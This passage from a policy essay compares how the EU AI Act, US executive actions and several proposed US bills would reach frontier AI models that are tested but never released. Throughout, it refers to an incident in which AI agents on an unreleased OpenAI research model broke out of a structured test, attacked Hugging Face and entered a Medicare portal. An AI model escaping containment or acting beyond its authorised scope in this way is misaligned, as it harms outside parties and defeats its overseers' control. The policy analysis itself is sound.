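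The Act also partly solves the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission when the panel has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. But if the model is internal, outsiders may have little evidence. These powers also apply to providers of general-purpose models, so a company could reply that it has placed nothing on the market and doesn't have to answer. The Commission would then have to win the argument about Recital 97 before it could see the documents.

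The US federal government relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking them to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before giving "trusted partners" access (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The order also told agencies to develop a classified process for assessing the models. This is the basis of the voluntary framework for testing cyber abilities. Because the review is timed to come before outside partners get access, a model that stays inside the company need not go through it.

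In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and focused on measures such as internal and external safety audits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House then set up a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, which has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An auditor could look at internal tests if the developer's contract allows it. A developer that misses the deadline would not be breaking the law.

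Yet a developer can suffer for refusing a voluntary request. Lau, Frame and Lennett report that the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its public models in June, and asked OpenAI the same month to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and a legal technology firm sued. The Department of Commerce lifted the controls at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider. The government therefore has considerable power over AI developers despite having few formal rules on AI safety.

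### Whether the federal bills reach an unreleased model

Three comprehensive bills were before Congress or in draft by early December. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws. The table also includes Anthropic's draft and a disclosure plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, as well as a narrower bill on emergency shutdown, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

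| Proposal | Main control | Does it reach a test of a model that is never released? |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Schiff) | Licence required before release; independent organisations verify | Not through the licence, since the developer never has to apply |
| Draft SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Government evaluators inside companies; binding safety standards | Probably. Evaluators test before internal deployment, and developers are liable for harm to outsiders |
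| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Published safety frameworks; licensed organisations verify | Partly. Frameworks must cover decisions on internal use, but not necessarily each test |
| Anthropic's draft | Periodic evaluations; power to block models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk | In principle, because the power covers use as well as release |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Ability to shut systems down; emergency orders | No. It covers only systems offered to others and leaves out incidents in structured tests |
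| Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan | Disclosure of how companies use AI to develop AI | Only if the company also uses the model in development |

The attack on Hugging Face is a good test of these proposals because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. Their bill has the highest penalties of the proposals, up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the attack began in a structured test with an unreleased model, so the attack would meet neither condition in the bill's definitions.

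MONITOR would not have required a licence for that model either. Its approach is strong for products, since the developer has to persuade somebody before customers get access. But if the licence is slow or uncertain, a developer has more reason to keep its best model internal and sell its output.

The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to solving the problem, because testing before internal deployment gives evaluators a reason to be on site early. A developer could still claim that a model was only under study and not yet deployed internally, but the evaluators could watch what staff did with it. The liability rule is useful even where the evaluators miss something. Hashim and colleagues describe it as making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If the final text has no exception for testing, Hugging Face could claim compensation without proving that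 OpenAI had deployed anything.

The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. This power would apply to development itself, so a company could not avoid it by staying in the research phase.

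FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three and has no binding federal safety standards. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan's new version would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build other models with little human involvement. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, a related bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how AI systems research and develop later models. Under these measures, as under the plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the government would learn about one of the most important internal uses, but not whether a cyber test is sealed.

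Anthropic's draft has a different weakness, which is its high threshold for blocking a model. Bot Mutiny, citing Politico, reports that the government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk that met the casualty and damage thresholds in California's definition of catastrophic risk. Nothing published about the Hugging Face attack suggests a risk on that scale. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. Anthropic calls its proposals sensible policies that Congress should adopt, and a high threshold does protect developers from arbitrary orders like those in June. About six weeks after the draft leaked, Amodei went further and proposed compulsory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally.

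None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but the president can veto their bills. Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Most of the SAFE draft would take effect only 18 months after enactment, although the emergency powers would start almost at once.

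### Voluntary norms and binding rules

The best argument for voluntary norms is that they can take effect sooner than laws. For a danger that may arise within months, a promise that works now could be more useful than a better law in two years. Developers signed the White House accord in September and are supposed to have outside auditors by the end of December. Illinois's compulsory audits start in 2028, and Wiblin notes that an ordinary Californian law passed in 2027 would also take effect in January 2028.

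Voluntary norms can also draw on the developers' knowledge and change as the technology does. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues warns that lawmakers may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. It defends California's approach of letting companies design their own safety practices while public bodies check what they claim. These are good reasons to leave technical details out of a statute, but companies don't hold all the relevant knowledge. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* acknowledges that only the government has access to classified intelligence, along with special expertise in biological, chemical and nuclear defence.

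Competition is the main reason to make the basic duties binding. A developer that seals its test environments, pauses after an alert and waits for an evaluator loses time to a rival that does none of this. Each developer may be willing to take these steps if the others must too. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) makes this argument for legally requiring independent monitors at every company. The executives who signed the accord are also asking for some regulation, so they presumably don't expect promises alone to hold.

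Companies can also get around voluntary norms by relabelling what they do. A company that has promised to evaluate models before deployment can technically keep that promise by deciding that it hasn't deployed anything yet. Several of the bills have the same gap, but a court or regulator decides what a statute means, while a company interprets its own voluntary promise.

A binding rule can still be weak in practice. The framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but CAISI could not block a release. Developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff to keep up. Similarly, the FDA can impose fines for missing trial results but has not done so.

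A middle course would put a few duties into law and leave the methods to a body that can revise them quickly. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July the White House was considering an independent regulator with industry input, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a regulator would bring in expertise and could adapt quickly, but there are only a handful of large developers, so the industry's representatives would be the companies it supervises. The law should at least set the duties that a company would be most tempted to reinterpret: containing tests, reporting escapes, and giving evaluators access to internal models.

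### Developers in other countries

A jurisdiction's laws have the most influence over companies that want to do business there. California can regulate developers who do business in the state, within limits, and the EU can threaten to close its market to companies that don't comply. Neither has much power over a foreign company that tests a model at home and never sells it abroad, even though the company's AI agents could attack a server anywhere.

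Australia is in this position with American developers. Its government plans to create a regulator alongside the reporting law it has promised for 2027. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was working inside OpenAI, where an Australian inspector would have no right of entry. The regulator could still require developers to report internal incidents as a condition of access to the Australian market, and it could accept inspections by a trusted authority in the developer's own country. If a developer had no Australian customers, the regulator would have to rely entirely on that authority.

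Many countries have little to offer such a partner. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, assessed 24 countries from public information. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Because public information shows what governments have announced, the assessment may overrate countries whose rules exist mainly on paper. The report recommends coordinated verification so that countries can check and compare safety commitments.

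The objection that strict national rules let foreign rivals overtake the companies that obey them has much less force against rules on testing than against a full pause. Amodei raises a version of it against a pause, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. Adding a second network barrier or hosting an evaluator in the office delays a developer far less than a pause would. A country that requires these measures also protects its own hospitals and banks from its developers' accidents, whatever other countries do.
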